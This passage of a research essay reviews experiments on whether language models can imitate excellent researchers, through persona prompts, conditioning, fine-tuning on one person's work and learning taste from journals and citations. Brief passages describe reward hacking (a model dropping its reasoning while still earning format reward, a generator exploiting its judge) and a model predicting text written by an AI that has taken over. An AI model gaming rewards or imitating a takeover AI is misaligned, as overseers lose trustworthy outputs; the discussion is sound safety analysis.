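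In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026) found a similar trade-off in newer models. They took real requests in which users had given a chatbot a role, and made a copy of each without the role. They also added instructions that a program could check, such as writing a fixed number of sentences. The table shows how scores changed when the role was present, in percentage points of each scale.

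| Model | Expert depth | Complete, usable output | Followed instructions exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | +7.7 | +10.2 | −20.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.2 | −4.7 | −17.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +10.5 | +3.9 | −29.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | +19.3 | +16.1 | −28.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +1.0 | +3.8 | −30.1 |

Some of the gains in depth look real. One user wanted code to predict sepsis in patients with brain and spinal injuries. The answer described a generic prediction method, but when the words "as a data scientist" were added to the request, it dealt with the rarity of sepsis in the data and warned that the usual treatment, giving a lot of fluid, can be dangerous after a brain injury. The gains in depth and usable output remained after correcting for the length of the answers. But Ji and colleagues could not establish whether the answers became more correct, because whether correctness rose or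 fell depended on which AI model judged it. The longer, more confident answers also tended to contain more unsupported details, such as invented statistics.

A persona therefore seems to change what a model includes in its answers more than it changes the model's knowledge. One reason may be that the word "expert" is only weak evidence that a document's author is excellent. Suppose that excellent researchers write 2% of documents, and that 30% of their documents and 10% of everyone else's are introduced as expert work. By Bayes' rule, asking for an expert then raises their share only from 2% to about 6%.

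Another reason is that nearly all the models in these tests were chatbots, which developers had already trained to give good answers. Karvonen's chess model gained most from a request for skill when something in the game had made it play badly, and a chatbot presumably doesn't answer badly by default. The tests are also only indirect evidence about a pure imitator, which lacks that training and might gain more from a good label. None of the tests required original research.

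### Describing a document that only an excellent researcher would write

A short persona gives the model very little evidence about the writer. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) proposes giving it much more. The paper treats a language model as a predictor of documents that could have appeared in its training data. The user describes a situation in which the next document would very probably be excellent human research, and the model predicts that document.

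Hubinger and colleagues give an example with GPT-3.5. When the prompt was only the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", the model wrote that there is no single solution. When they added "ARC Technical Report" to the title (ARC is an alignment research group), it wrote an introduction to a supposed full solution. They point out that the second response shows only that the model predicted a document presented as a solution, which might not be its best attempt at solving the problem.

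A user could narrow down the possibilities by adding evidence to the prompt, such as detailed technical reviews of the document, news reports about it and signed endorsements from known researchers. If developers marked every training document with its true date and web address, a user could also ask for a post on a particular research forum and be less likely to get a parody from somewhere else.

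A more modest version would imitate one researcher on their best days, after a good night's sleep and in a good mood. Hubinger and colleagues think that a long run of such days could be very useful, since a researcher's best and worst days differ so much. Imitating them would also require far less of the model than producing a breakthrough, but good days may be hard to identify in the training data because few researchers record how they slept.

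They accept that a model predicting human work can at most produce what some group of people could plausibly have produced. They estimate this limit to be roughly what very capable people could do in about five years under perfect conditions. That is far above what the average researcher could do, and would be enough for the plans this approach is meant to serve.

A more serious problem is that the best explanation for a brilliant document may be that an AI wrote it. An exceptionally strong game of chess was almost certainly played by people in 1990 and by computers in 2022. Suppose AI systems write 1% of the documents on some topic, and one in 100 of these is brilliant, compared with one in 10,000 of those written by people. Then about half of the brilliant documents are by AI, and a model asked for one will imitate an AI about half the time. The argument that imitation is safe because people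 are fairly safe does not apply in those cases.

Developers could remove AI-written text from the training data, though they would probably miss some of it. They could also use only older text, but that would leave out recent research. Hubinger and colleagues also suggest starting with an ordinary request and making it more demanding only until the results stop improving. Beyond that point, a more demanding request makes the model more likely to predict what an AI would write, without improving the work.

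### How unlikely a document can one ask for?

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, objects that imitation can improve on ordinary work only by a limited amount. He measures a request in bits, where asking for something with a probability of 1 in 2ⁿ takes n bits, so one in 32 takes 5 bits and one in a million takes about 20. The more bits a request takes, the further the model has to generalise from its data.

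His main example is a request for one of his own posts from the year 2050. A model that generalises poorly will produce something he could have written today. A model that generalises well might predict that AI will have taken over by 2050, and produce what such an AI would write under his name. The request is useful only between these extremes, and nobody knows how wide that range is. Very unlikely conditions also tend to have strange explanations. If humanity had a one-in-a-million chance of avoiding an AI takeover, most of the worlds in which it succeeded might be ones where an asteroid or a nuclear war had stopped AI development, rather than ones where researchers had finished their work.

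One reply is that an improbable request isn't necessarily difficult. If each day has an even chance of rain, any particular ten-day sequence of wet and dry days has a probability of 1 in 1,024, so specifying it takes 10 bits, but a model can easily continue a story set in that weather. Specifying a researcher with a one-in-a-thousand level of ability also takes about 10 bits. Whether the model can imitate that researcher depends on whether it has learned how such a person works, which the number of bits doesn't measure.

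Another suggestion is to prompt the model for the work of a researcher who has spent 30 years in a quiet, well-funded institute, without giving a date. Wentworth answers that all the training text comes from our world, where any document that begins with such a description is by someone imagining that researcher. The model will therefore learn to predict what such a writer would imagine. Supporters of the idea think better prompts could avoid this problem, but Wentworth doubts it.

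Others would avoid distant futures and imitate today's researchers, perhaps by simulating the same day repeatedly, each time with notes from the previous rounds. This seems the best answer to the objection, because these researchers exist and have left some record, but it means not asking directly for work far beyond theirs. Wentworth himself thinks that if a very capable model appeared suddenly, it would be right to try asking it for alignment research from the near future.

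### Imitations of a breakthrough

Even a harmless request for a breakthrough may produce only something that looks like one. Until the 1990s, every announced proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was wrong. An ideal predictor trained on the mathematics of that time and asked to continue a paper titled "A proof of Fermat's Last Theorem" would most likely write another wrong proof, and as predictors approached this ideal, their mistakes would become harder to find.

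Using dates in prompts has the same problem. Hubinger and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 tended to write as if in the present, even when they told it the date was different. An earlier version often labeled newspaper extracts fake when they were dated after 2022, though it accepted the same extracts with earlier dates. The pattern was erratic, so this is weak evidence, but a model that labels such text fake would presumably write fiction when asked for a paper from the future.

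The discussion of *Language models can generate superior text compared to their input* considers a model trained on scientific papers up to 2010, each with its date and title, then asked for papers from 2020. To predict them well, the model would have to make ten years of discoveries, but it might instead write papers that someone could have made up in 2010. Some discoveries can be worked out from earlier papers, but others can't, such as the properties of a bacterium that nobody has found yet.

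Hubinger and colleagues suggest that training on documents in order of date would reward a model for anticipating later discoveries. The model would always be predicting text newer than anything it had seen, though usually only slightly newer, and they are unsure whether it would learn to look years ahead. In fields where people can check results, a user could request many breakthroughs and discard the fakes, but in conceptual research the people checking might not be able to identify them.

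## Does training on one person's work copy the ability or the style?

A developer who wants a model to work like a particular researcher can fine-tune it on everything that person has written, rather than just naming them in a prompt. This is roughly what Carlsmith has in mind for Bob. Experiments with novelists, a philosopher and chess players show that such training can capture much of what is distinctive about a person, but it is much less clear that it captures their ability.

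There is reason to expect a model to learn a researcher's style before their ability. A typical science laureate's 171 papers contain about 1.6 million tokens. If each paper reflects ten important choices, such as which effect to look for, the papers contain 1,710 examples of the laureate's judgement, but nearly all of the tokens carry some evidence of how the laureate writes. A model could therefore predict the text noticeably better after learning only the writing habits.

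### Writing in a famous author's voice

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared how well AI models and 28 writers from leading American creative writing programmes could imitate 50 award-winning authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. For each author, the writers received 20 excerpts, a description of the author's style and a detailed account of what happens in another passage by the same author. They then wrote their own version of that passage in up to 450 words. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro worked from the same instructions.

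Readers compared a human version with an AI version without knowing which was which. In one task they chose the better written version. In the other they also saw the author's original passage, and chose the version closer to it in style. The expert readers were the same 28 writers, who never judged their own work. The other 516 readers were college-educated members of the public.

For each of 30 living authors on the list, the researchers then fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on the author's complete works. They cut the books into passages of 250 to 650 words, had GPT-4o describe what happened in each passage, and trained the copy to write the passage from the description. They left the test passages out of the training data.

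The table gives the odds ratio for each comparison, which is the odds that readers chose the AI version divided by the odds that they chose the human one. If readers choose the AI version with frequency p, this ratio is (p/(1 − p))². A ratio of 8.16 means that readers chose the AI version 74% of the time, a smaller advantage than the ratio may suggest. The percentages in brackets come from this formula.

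| Readers | Question | Instructions only | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | Closer to the author's style | 0.16 (29%) | 8.16 (74%) |
| Experts | Better written | 0.13 (27%) | 1.87 (58%) |
| General readers | Closer to the author's style | 1.06 (51%) | 16.65 (80%) |
| General readers | Better written | 1.82 (57%) | 5.42 (70%) |

Fine-tuning reversed the experts' preferences on both questions, but it helped more with style than with quality. The 95% confidence interval for quality runs from about 52% to 63%, so the experts' preference for the AI versions could be very slight.

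The amount of text by each author made almost no difference to the results. The fine-tuned models won most of their comparisons on style for 29 of the 30 authors and on quality for 28, although Haruki Murakami had 22 books to train on and Tony Tulathimutte only two. Judging by the prices Chakrabarty and colleagues give, the cheapest model needed under a million tokens of training, less than a typical laureate's papers contain. But GPT-4o had probably seen many of these books, or at least reviews of them, before fine-tuning. Two books may be enough to bring out what a model learned about an author in earlier training, but too few to teach it about an author it hasn't seen.

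Some of the improvement also came from making the prose less like a chatbot's. An AI detector flagged 97% of the passages models wrote from instructions alone, but only 3% of those from the fine-tuned models, and the expert readers had tended to dislike flagged passages. Training on any good novelist might remove a model's clichés, so comparing each model with one fine-tuned on a different author would help to show how much it had learned about its own author.

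Prompting seems to be a weaker way to capture how someone writes. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) describes AI copies of individuals that told stories on their behalf. In English, richer personal profiles brought the meaning of the copies' stories closer to what the people wrote, but the writing remained recognisably non-human.

A 450-word passage tests whether a writer can choose words well, keep up a voice and avoid false notes, and expert readers can judge all of this. But the instructions supplied the characters, the events and their order, so the original author had already made the harder decisions. The human writers were also imitating someone else, and nobody judged whether the AI passages were better than the author's own. The experiment therefore shows that a model can beat trained writers at imitating Han Kang, but not that it can write as well as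 she does or plan a novel. A similar test in research would give a model the argument and results of one of Bob's papers and ask it to write a page of the paper in his prose.

### Answers that experts mistake for the original

Philosophy is a closer comparison for conceptual alignment research, which also consists mostly of argument. In *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher*, Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on the works of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. They asked Dennett and the model the same ten philosophical questions, and kept the model's first four answers to each instead of choosing the best ones. Participants then tried to pick out Dennett's answer from the five.

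Twenty-five experts on Dennett's work tried to pick his answers out from a model's. They succeeded 51% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing and the 80% the researchers had predicted. Readers of philosophy blogs did almost as well, at 48%, while ordinary participants did not do significantly better than chance. On two of the ten questions, the experts chose one of the model's answers more often than Dennett's.

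Dennett's answers got 51% of the experts' choices, which leaves about 12% on average for each of the model's answers. So the experts could see a difference, even though they were wrong about half the time. GPT-3 is now a very old model, and a current one would probably be harder to detect. Strasser, one of the three researchers, concludes in *On pitfalls (and advantages) of sophisticated large language models* (2023) that people can no longer reliably tell whether a machine wrote a text.

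The experts judged who wrote each answer, not whether the argument was sound or new. A model could do well by restating positions Dennett had already published, or even by making a bad argument, as long as it was one he might have made.

The result is a little worrying for the plan to imitate Bob. If the people who know his work best can't tell his answers from a model's, they may trust the model as much as they trust him. But the experiment gives no reason to think a model that sounds like Bob would also find the problems he would.

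### Telling a person from their group

A model of one person can also look accurate only because that person resembles other people. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tests how well models predict people's answers to personality questionnaires. In many of its tests, the average error was low, but the predictions stayed close to the population average and contained little information about the individual. To find out what a model has learned about one person, we have to compare it with a model of similar people.

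Chess makes this comparison easy. Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Imitate with Less*, developed a method called Maia4All that adapts Maia-2, which predicts the moves of players in a given rating group, to individual players. It works in two steps:

1. Train Maia-2 further on 1,100 players with long records, 100 from each rating group. Each player gets their own list of 128 numbers, which adjusts the model's predictions.
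2. For a new player, use a second network to find similar players among the 1,100, and blend their numbers to get a starting point. Then adjust only these numbers to fit the new player's moves, and leave the rest of the model unchanged.

With about 20 games from the new player, the model predicted 53.2% of that person's moves, compared with 51.5% for Maia-2. An earlier method needed about 5,000 games for a similar gain. Most of the improvement seems to come from the player's own games and their resemblance to other players. When the researchers gave the retrained model only a player's rating group, it predicted 50.1% of moves, fewer than Maia-2.

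So with 20 games from a player, the model correctly predicts about two more moves in every hundred. Tang and colleagues separate the results by strength only for players with about 2,500 games. In a version that started from the player's rating group, the gain was about 2.2 percentage points for players rated up to 1600 and for those between 1600 and 2000, but only 1.1 points for players above 2000, roughly the top 10%. Their gain was smaller even though Maia-2 puts everyone above 2000 into a single group, which should leave more for a personal model to correct. Perhaps strong players differ less from each other because they more often agree on the best move.

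Personal data improved the predictions only slightly, but players were easy to recognise. From about 20 games, the method could pick the right player out of 1,100 candidates 89% of the time. Kuboki and colleagues' method needed as many games to sort players into just eight rating groups with about the same accuracy. A similar network could also recognise writers, identifying which of 100 had written a passage of about 1,500 words 94.7% of the time.

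These figures suggest that a person can have a very distinctive style that is little help in predicting what they will do next. Small preferences, such as a favourite opening or turn of phrase, are enough to identify someone if they recur often, but they may have little to do with why the person wins. Tang and colleagues tested how well the models predict people's moves, but not whether a model of a strong player wins as many games as the player does.

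### Predicting a scientist's next paper

*MirrorMind* (2025) applies the idea to researchers, though it uses prompts instead of fine-tuning. For each scientist, the system stores passages from their papers, summarizes how their interests changed over time, and maps the concepts they use and how they tend to reason. When someone asks a question, the system looks up the relevant material and gives it to a general language model, with instructions to answer as that scientist.

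The test covered 200 randomly chosen scientists with 30 to 60 publications each. Half of the questions asked whether the scientist had worked on a particular concept. The other half gave summaries of ten papers and asked which one the scientist wrote next. The table shows how often the two underlying models chose the right paper. Random guessing would give 10%.

| Underlying model | Without the stored record | Best rival memory system | MirrorMind |
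|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 37.4% | 46.8% | 49.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 42.1% | 47.5% | 52.4% |

The personal record clearly helped, but the models were already far above chance without it. Some of the gain from the record may come from recognising the scientist's subject, since a chemist who has published ten papers on catalysts will probably write another one.

A second test partly addressed this problem. The models had to pick the set of keywords that belonged to a researcher's next paper, and the wrong options came mainly from papers in the same journal or from works the researcher had cited. The personal record added much less here, raising the number of correct answers from 74 to 80 out of 151 for Qwen3-14B and from 79 to 83 for GPT-4o-mini.

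Even a perfect score would be weak evidence of ability, because the test gives a model equal credit for predicting a scientist's next paper whether that paper was a good choice or a poor one. The most original choices are presumably the hardest to predict from someone's earlier work. The 200 scientists were also sampled at random, so few of them are likely to be exceptional.

One experiment with *MirrorMind* did involve solving problems. For each of 50 very difficult questions that crossed several fields, the system selected models of up to 24 relevant scientists, used them to propose approaches, and passed a combined plan to another AI model. With the plans, that model's score rose from 6% to 12%, or from three correct answers to six. Three more correct answers is a small gain, and a plan written without reference to any scientist might have helped as much, so the model with no plan is a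 weak comparison. The real scientists also weren't asked how they would have approached the questions.

### Learning what one researcher likes

Choosing between ideas is closer to research taste than predicting a topic is, and a developer can collect many such choices from one person. In *TIGER*, Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026) took 400 real requests for research ideas and had AI models suggest five ideas for each. Two PhD researchers rated all 2,000 ideas from −2 to 2 according to how much they liked them. Three AI models also rated them, using a more detailed scale.

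The researchers trained a separate reward model, which predicts a judge's scores, on each set of ratings and tested each model on pairs of ideas from 80 requests it had not trained on. The model for the first PhD researcher ranked 77% of pairs in that person's preferred order, and the model for the second ranked 80% correctly. This is encouraging, since people's tastes in research might have been too inconsistent to learn.

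But each person's reward model predicted the other person's preferences almost as well, at about 75% in both directions. Training on the right person therefore added only 2 points for one researcher and 5 for the other. Even this may be slightly too high, because the researchers used the same 80 requests to decide which version of each reward model to keep. Most of what the models learned seems to be something the two people had in common. It could be a shared sense of what makes a good idea, or just a shared dislike of vague ones. (Models can also learn the taste of a whole field.)

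Reward models trained on the AI judges' ratings did much worse, ordering between 46% and 67% of the two people's pairs correctly. Part of the gap may be because those models also received a literature review, while the ones trained on human ratings did not. Still, the result suggests that a general AI judge can't simply stand in for a particular researcher.

Gu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a small model, with 8 billion parameters, to generate new ideas. The model wrote eight ideas for each request, and the training favoured those that the person's reward model scored highly. The reward also penalised faults such as repackaging earlier work or making unsupported claims. Another model rewrote each idea in neutral language before it was scored for taste, so that persuasive wording would not earn a higher score.

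In 69 of 76 comparisons, one of the AI judges preferred the full version's ideas to those of a version without the penalties for poor quality. A learned taste was therefore not a safe target by itself, because the model could find ideas that scored well without being good. The method is reward optimisation, so we can't infer from its results how well imitation alone would have worked. It also reintroduces the risks that imitation was supposed to avoid.

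The two researchers also compared the tailored ideas with ideas from GPT-4.1, without knowing which were which. One preferred the tailored idea in 19 of 30 pairs and the other in 17. If they had no preference, results at least this favourable would occur about 10% and 29% of the time. This is weak evidence of an advantage, although matching GPT-4.1 with such a small model is impressive. The AI judges also compared ideas tailored to them with ideas tailored to another judge, and preferred their own in every pairing. The two researchers did not make this comparison.

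The experiment measured what the researchers liked, and nobody carried out the ideas to see which ones worked. The two researchers were not selected for exceptional ability either. A developer could repeat the procedure with someone with an outstanding record of choosing problems, but 2,000 ratings would take a lot of that person's time, and the result might again be mostly preferences that their colleagues share.

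### The experiment still missing

No one seems to have published a test of whether a model trained on one researcher's work solves new problems as that researcher would. Such a test would need at least two models. A developer could fine-tune one copy of a base model on everything a leading researcher had written before a certain date, and another copy on the same amount of text by ordinary researchers in the same field. Both models and the researcher would then attempt the same new problems.

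Suppose the leading researcher solves 12 of 20 problems and the model trained on ordinary researchers solves 5. If the model trained on the leading researcher also solves 5, the training has probably copied only style, but if it solves 10, it has probably copied some of the ability too. It also matters which problems it solves, because a model that succeeded mainly where the researcher failed might be very useful but would not have copied much of the researcher's ability. Starting from a base model is important because current chatbots have learned a lot from reward and might solve most of the problems whoever they were imitating.

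The scoring would have to allow for people's inconsistency, as some survey research does. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) describes work by Park and colleagues in which AI copies, built from interviews and surveys, reproduced people's survey answers 86% as well as the people reproduced their own answers on another occasion. A researcher could attempt some similar problems several weeks apart to show how closely even a perfect copy should match.

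Chess would be the easiest place to start testing this. A developer could fine-tune two copies of one model on the same number of games, one on a grandmaster's and the other on a good amateur's, and have both play rated games. The test is also easy when one AI model copies another, since the original can attempt any number of new problems. Research is much harder to test because important problems can take months, and few leading researchers would want to spend that long on a test. Shorter tasks could cover parts of the job, such as finding a serious error in a draft or predicting which of several experiments will work. Conceptual alignment research may have no agreed answers to score against, so developers would have to test the method in other fields and hope that the result carries over.

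## Can research judgement be learned from the record of what succeeded?

A single researcher leaves few records of their choices, but a whole field leaves many. Journals sort papers by prestige, researchers cite some papers and ignore others, and published experiments show which of two methods worked better. Several groups have trained models on these records to judge research ideas, and the models do well, sometimes better than human experts. But they learn the judgement of a field, which may differ from that of its best members. Models also still seem much worse at proposing ideas than at judging them.

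### Predicting where a paper appeared

Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, reduced recent articles from eight fields to short pitches that kept the research question and theory but left out the methods, results, authors and journal. Experts sorted each field's journals into four tiers, from "exceptional" to "limited". The researchers then fine-tuned models on 2,094 to 5,593 other pitches per field to predict the tier of the journal that published each article.

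The training only raised the probability of the correct tier and used no reward. This is close to plain imitation, except that the model copies the combined decisions of many editors and reviewers instead of one person's behaviour.

The best model for each field chose the correct tier for 55.0% (public administration) to 85.5% (psychology) of pitches. In management, 48 journal editors and editorial board members, 174 junior researchers and 11 frontier models (the leading general-purpose models of the time) judged the same 120 pitches. The majority votes below exclude ties.

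| Judge | Correct tier |
|---|---|
| Best fine-tuned model | 59.2% |
| Editors, majority vote | 41.6% |
| Junior researchers, majority vote | 40.8% |
| Best frontier model | 38.8% |
| Editors, individual average | 36.2% |
| Frontier models, average | 31.1% |
| Random guessing | 25% |

These figures probably exaggerate how much the training improved the models' judgement. When asked only which of two pitches came from the higher tier, a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 76.0% for GPT-4.1 without the training and 77.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. So frontier models could already rank ideas fairly well, but they were poor at assigning them to tiers. Claude Opus 4.6 put 87% of the pitches in a single tier. Similarly, the editors agreed moderately about which pitches were better, but their agreement on the exact tier was barely above chance. Much of the training's benefit therefore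 came from learning a field's grading scale, which matters less for choosing a project than being able to rank the options.

Gong and colleagues conclude that scientific taste belongs partly to institutions. Individual reviewers are inconsistent, but journals combine thousands of their decisions over decades, so a model can learn a standard that no single editor could put into words. They call this standard an example of Collins's collective tacit knowledge, although Collins thought that people could acquire such knowledge only by taking part.

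The models may instead have learned which topics and phrases each tier's journals favour. Gong and colleagues doubt this because models without fine-tuning did little better than chance, but fine-tuning could have taught the models these clues. When the researchers cut the pitches down to short statements of the idea, the accuracy of the fine-tuned GPT-4.1 fell only from 55.0% to 49.2%, while that of the much smaller GPT-4.1-nano fell from 57.5% to 33.3%. This suggests that the small model relied on how the pitches were written and that the large one learned something about the ideas themselves.

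### Predicting which idea works

Experiments measure an idea more directly than a journal's prestige does. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of competing ideas from AI papers, such as two ways to get a chatbot to break its rules. Each pair had results on at least three standard tests, and the better idea was the one that won on most of them. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs and gave it a tool for finding earlier papers. They tested it on 1,585 other pairs, each with at least one idea published after the model's training data ended. A prediction counted only if the model chose the same idea when the order was swapped.

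Fine-tuning raised accuracy from 51.4% to 77.0%. The system was about equally accurate whether the newer or the older idea had won, so guessing which idea was the authors' own can't explain most of the result. That guess would be right for many published pairs, because papers mostly report methods that beat their rivals.

The researchers also asked 25 specialists in language processing to judge 45 of the pairs, with five people voting on each. The system got 29 right and the majority vote got 22. The best specialists on each topic together got 27, but that figure is too generous because Wen and colleagues chose them by their scores on the same pairs. With so few pairs, the system's true accuracy on this kind of question could be from about 50% to 77%. The specialists had written an average of 19 papers each and spent about nine minutes on each pair. A leading researcher choosing a project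 would presumably think for longer.

The most demanding test used 33 unpublished comparisons in which other researchers had spent an average of 103 hours carrying out each new idea. The system got 21 right. Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time, so this is only weak evidence that the system's judgement extends to unpublished ideas.

A small model can learn the same task. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan built 11,488 pairs of ideas from public leaderboards for *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026). Their fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model chose the winner 77.1% of the time, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5 without fine-tuning. But it scored only 63.4% on Wen and colleagues' pairs, so some of what it learned was specific to its dataset.

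Winning on an existing test is also a narrow kind of success, because a project that opens up a new subject may have no competing work or existing test to be measured against.

### Why examples worked better than rewards

Gong and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning on the management pitches. The model wrote out its reasoning, chose a tier, and earned a reward based on its choice. It reached 40.3%, well below the 55.0% to 59.2% of the models that learned directly from labels. They argue that people can't fully state what makes an idea good, so a model that has to reason in words misses some of what it could otherwise recognise. They cite psychological research showing that people made worse judgements after trying to explain them. Similarly, GPT-5.5 did slightly worse across the eight fields when it reasoned at length (31.2%) than when it answered directly (32.3%).

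A simpler explanation is also possible: the reward gives the model less information than a correct label does. With four equally common tiers, a label provides up to 2 bits, while a model that guesses at chance and learns only whether it was right gets about 0.8 bits. The reward also reinforces whatever reasoning came before a lucky guess, even if it was nonsense. Wen and colleagues saw a related problem when they fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on its own written reasoning, keeping only examples that had led to the right answer. Accuracy was 48.0%, compared with 77.0% for training on the answers alone.

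In Mule and colleagues' experiments, plain supervised training beat all four versions of reinforcement learning on the main test, but two of those versions did better than it on Wen and colleagues' pairs, and the better of the two reached 67.5%. Reinforcement learning also led one model to stop reasoning while still receiving the reward for using the right format, and another to justify its choices by calling an idea "more recent" when it had no information about dates.

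Still, these results are encouraging for imitation, because a model can learn a useful part of a field's judgement by predicting recorded outcomes, with no reward signal and only a few thousand examples.

### From citations to new ideas

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) used a much larger record in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*. They formed 720,341 pairs of papers matched by subfield and date, and trained a judge to predict from the titles and abstracts which paper in each pair had more citations. The table shows how often their 30-billion-parameter judge was right before and after training. As in Wen and colleagues' test, an answer counted as right only if the judge chose the same paper whichever was shown first.

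| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Other papers from the fields it trained on | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Papers from 2025, after the training period | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Reviewers' scores at a machine-learning conference | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Online attention | 78.1% | 86.3% |
| Physics papers, after training only on computer science | 64.4% | 70.9% |

In the main test, the more-cited paper had at least 32 more citations than the other and at least twice as many, which excluded close calls. GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% on this test without any special training, so a general model already had most of the ability that the judge gained from training. The last row suggests that some signs of a successful paper are shared across fields. But training on all fields, including physics, raised accuracy on physics to 81.2%, so most of the possible gain on physics did not carry over from training on computer science.

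Tong and colleagues then used a smaller judge to train an idea generator. For each highly cited paper, the generator wrote several follow-up ideas, and the judge compared every pair. An idea's reward was the fraction of its comparisons it won, so in a group of eight, an idea that beat six others would earn 6/7.

Both steps optimise a reward. The judge received a reward for each correct prediction, although the results of Gong and colleagues suggest that supervised training might also have worked for this step. The generator learned to write what the judge preferred, with the usual risk that it will exploit the judge's mistakes.

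A panel of three other language models preferred the trained generator's ideas to those of the original model 81.5% of the time. But a generator trained with a judge that had no citation training also won 73.0% of its comparisons, so only about 8.5 points came from the judge's citation training. Against three leading models, the trained generator won 54.2% of comparisons on average, but it lost to Gemini 3 Pro more often than it won.

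Nobody carried out the ideas, and language models' ratings of them are unreliable. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (Yu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) found correlations of only 0.36 to 0.39 between language models' and experts' ratings of originality. The generator may only have learned to write ideas that other models rate as important.

### What models propose when nobody gives them the choices

The judges in these experiments chose between existing ideas. Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, tested whether models could come up with the ideas themselves. They collected the literature of four areas of AI and computing up to the end of 2025, and had six models write more than 90,000 research proposals using only that literature. They then compared the proposals with the papers published between January and August 2026.

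One score measured how much the proposals' citations overlapped with those of the new papers. If a proposal and a paper each cite 20 works and share 5, their overlap is 5/35, or 14%. The other score measured how many of the new papers' problems, motivations, approaches and plans also appeared among the proposals, with more weight for rarer matches. Zhong and colleagues also calculated how well the 2026 papers matched one another and called this the human level. On average, the models reached 26% of the human level on citations and 18% on ideas.

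Part of this gap comes from how the comparison was set up. Most sets of proposals contained 300, while an area had between 1,136 and 5,188 new papers that could match each other. But when the researchers made some sets up to 17 times larger, as large as the human literature, the scores levelled off well below the human level. The people who wrote the 2026 papers could also respond to the same new results and to each other's work, which the models had no access to. No group of people attempted the task with literature frozen at 2025, so we don't know how well they would have done. Most of the models were also small or inexpensive, and nobody had trained them to propose research.

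Zhong and colleagues think the main weakness is in turning a known problem into a concrete approach. *TastyBench*, an online essay on measuring research taste, similarly distinguishes strategic taste, which is choosing a problem, from tactical taste, which is choosing how to approach it. In one area, a set of proposals covered almost all the tasks and methods in the human papers, but only about half of the combinations. However, people also match each other much less often on approaches than on problems. Compared with how often people match each other, one model, Llama 4 Scout, was about equally far behind on every part of an idea.

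A proposal that matches no human paper could still be a good idea that everyone has overlooked. To check this, 11 reviewers rated 192 proposals and papers without knowing which were which. The table gives average scores out of 100.

| Documents | Overall | Feasibility | Expected success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human papers with a matching AI proposal | 50.0 | 74.5 | 69.0 |
| Human papers with no match | 49.0 | 76.3 | 72.4 |
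| AI proposals with a matching human paper | 39.2 | 66.2 | 54.2 |
| AI proposals with no match | 37.9 | 61.5 | 46.6 |

The unmatched proposals did worst on all three measures, so most of them don't seem to be overlooked opportunities. The comparison somewhat favours the human papers, because their ideas had usually worked well enough to publish. Reviewers also identified 86% of the AI proposals as AI-written, which may have influenced their scores.

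Matching the human literature is a poor measure of quality. Llama 4 Scout matched the most human ideas but received the lowest ratings, scoring 22.5 overall. DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched very few but scored 46.9, close to the human average of 49.5.

Training can improve proposals too. In *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models, without using a reward, on 2,823 proposals that an AI had reconstructed from 2024 papers. Their best model's score for similarity to 2025 papers rose from 63.0 to 69.7. Graduate students then compared 60 of its proposals with proposals based on real papers. They preferred the model's proposal in 25 cases and the paper-based one in 25, with 10 ties.

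This is the best evidence here that a model can learn to propose research by imitation. But each proposal started with a research question from a real paper and up to five earlier papers that had probably inspired it, so someone else had already made the most important choice, which was what to study.

### Why judging is easier

Choosing the better of two ideas is easier than proposing a good one. A random guess between two ideas is right half the time, but almost everything a model could propose is mediocre or wrong.

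A good judge can still make up for a mediocre proposer to some extent. Suppose the quality of proposals follows a bell curve, and a judge picks the better of two random proposals 77% of the time. If its errors are normally distributed too, its scores have a correlation with true quality of

sin(π × (0.77 − 0.5)) = 0.75

The best of 100 proposals is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. With a correlation of 0.75, the judge's top-ranked proposal is on average 0.75 × 2.5, or 1.9, standard deviations above the mean, in about the top 3% of all proposals. For a judge that is right 60% of the time, the correlation is 0.31 and the top-ranked proposal is in around the top 22%.

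However, the judge can only choose from the proposals it is given. If one proposal in 1,000 contains an exceptional approach, a batch of 100 has about a 10% chance of including it. More proposals would help, but the levelling off in *IdeaTaste* suggests that some human approaches hardly ever appear, no matter how many proposals a model writes. Training the generator to produce ideas the judge prefers doesn't fully solve this either, because the training can't favour an exceptional idea unless the judge recognises it.

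### Consensus and the best judge in the field

Gong and colleagues scored the editors by how well they predicted journals' decisions, so the models' higher scores don't show that the models were better at recognising good ideas. Training on many decisions averages out reviewers' random mistakes but keeps the mistakes most of them share.

Suppose that 10% of ideas are excellent, and that the top journals accept 60% of the excellent ideas and 20% of the others. A quarter of the ideas they publish would then be excellent. If the field's best judge would accept 90% of the excellent ideas and 5% of the others, two-thirds of that person's choices would be excellent. A model that copied the journals perfectly would still choose excellent ideas only a quarter of the time, and more data from the same journals wouldn't help, because the record doesn't label the best judge's opinions separately. *TIGER*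 had a similar difficulty with two individual researchers, since most of what its models learned about one person's taste also applied to the other's.

### Does the record reward fashion?

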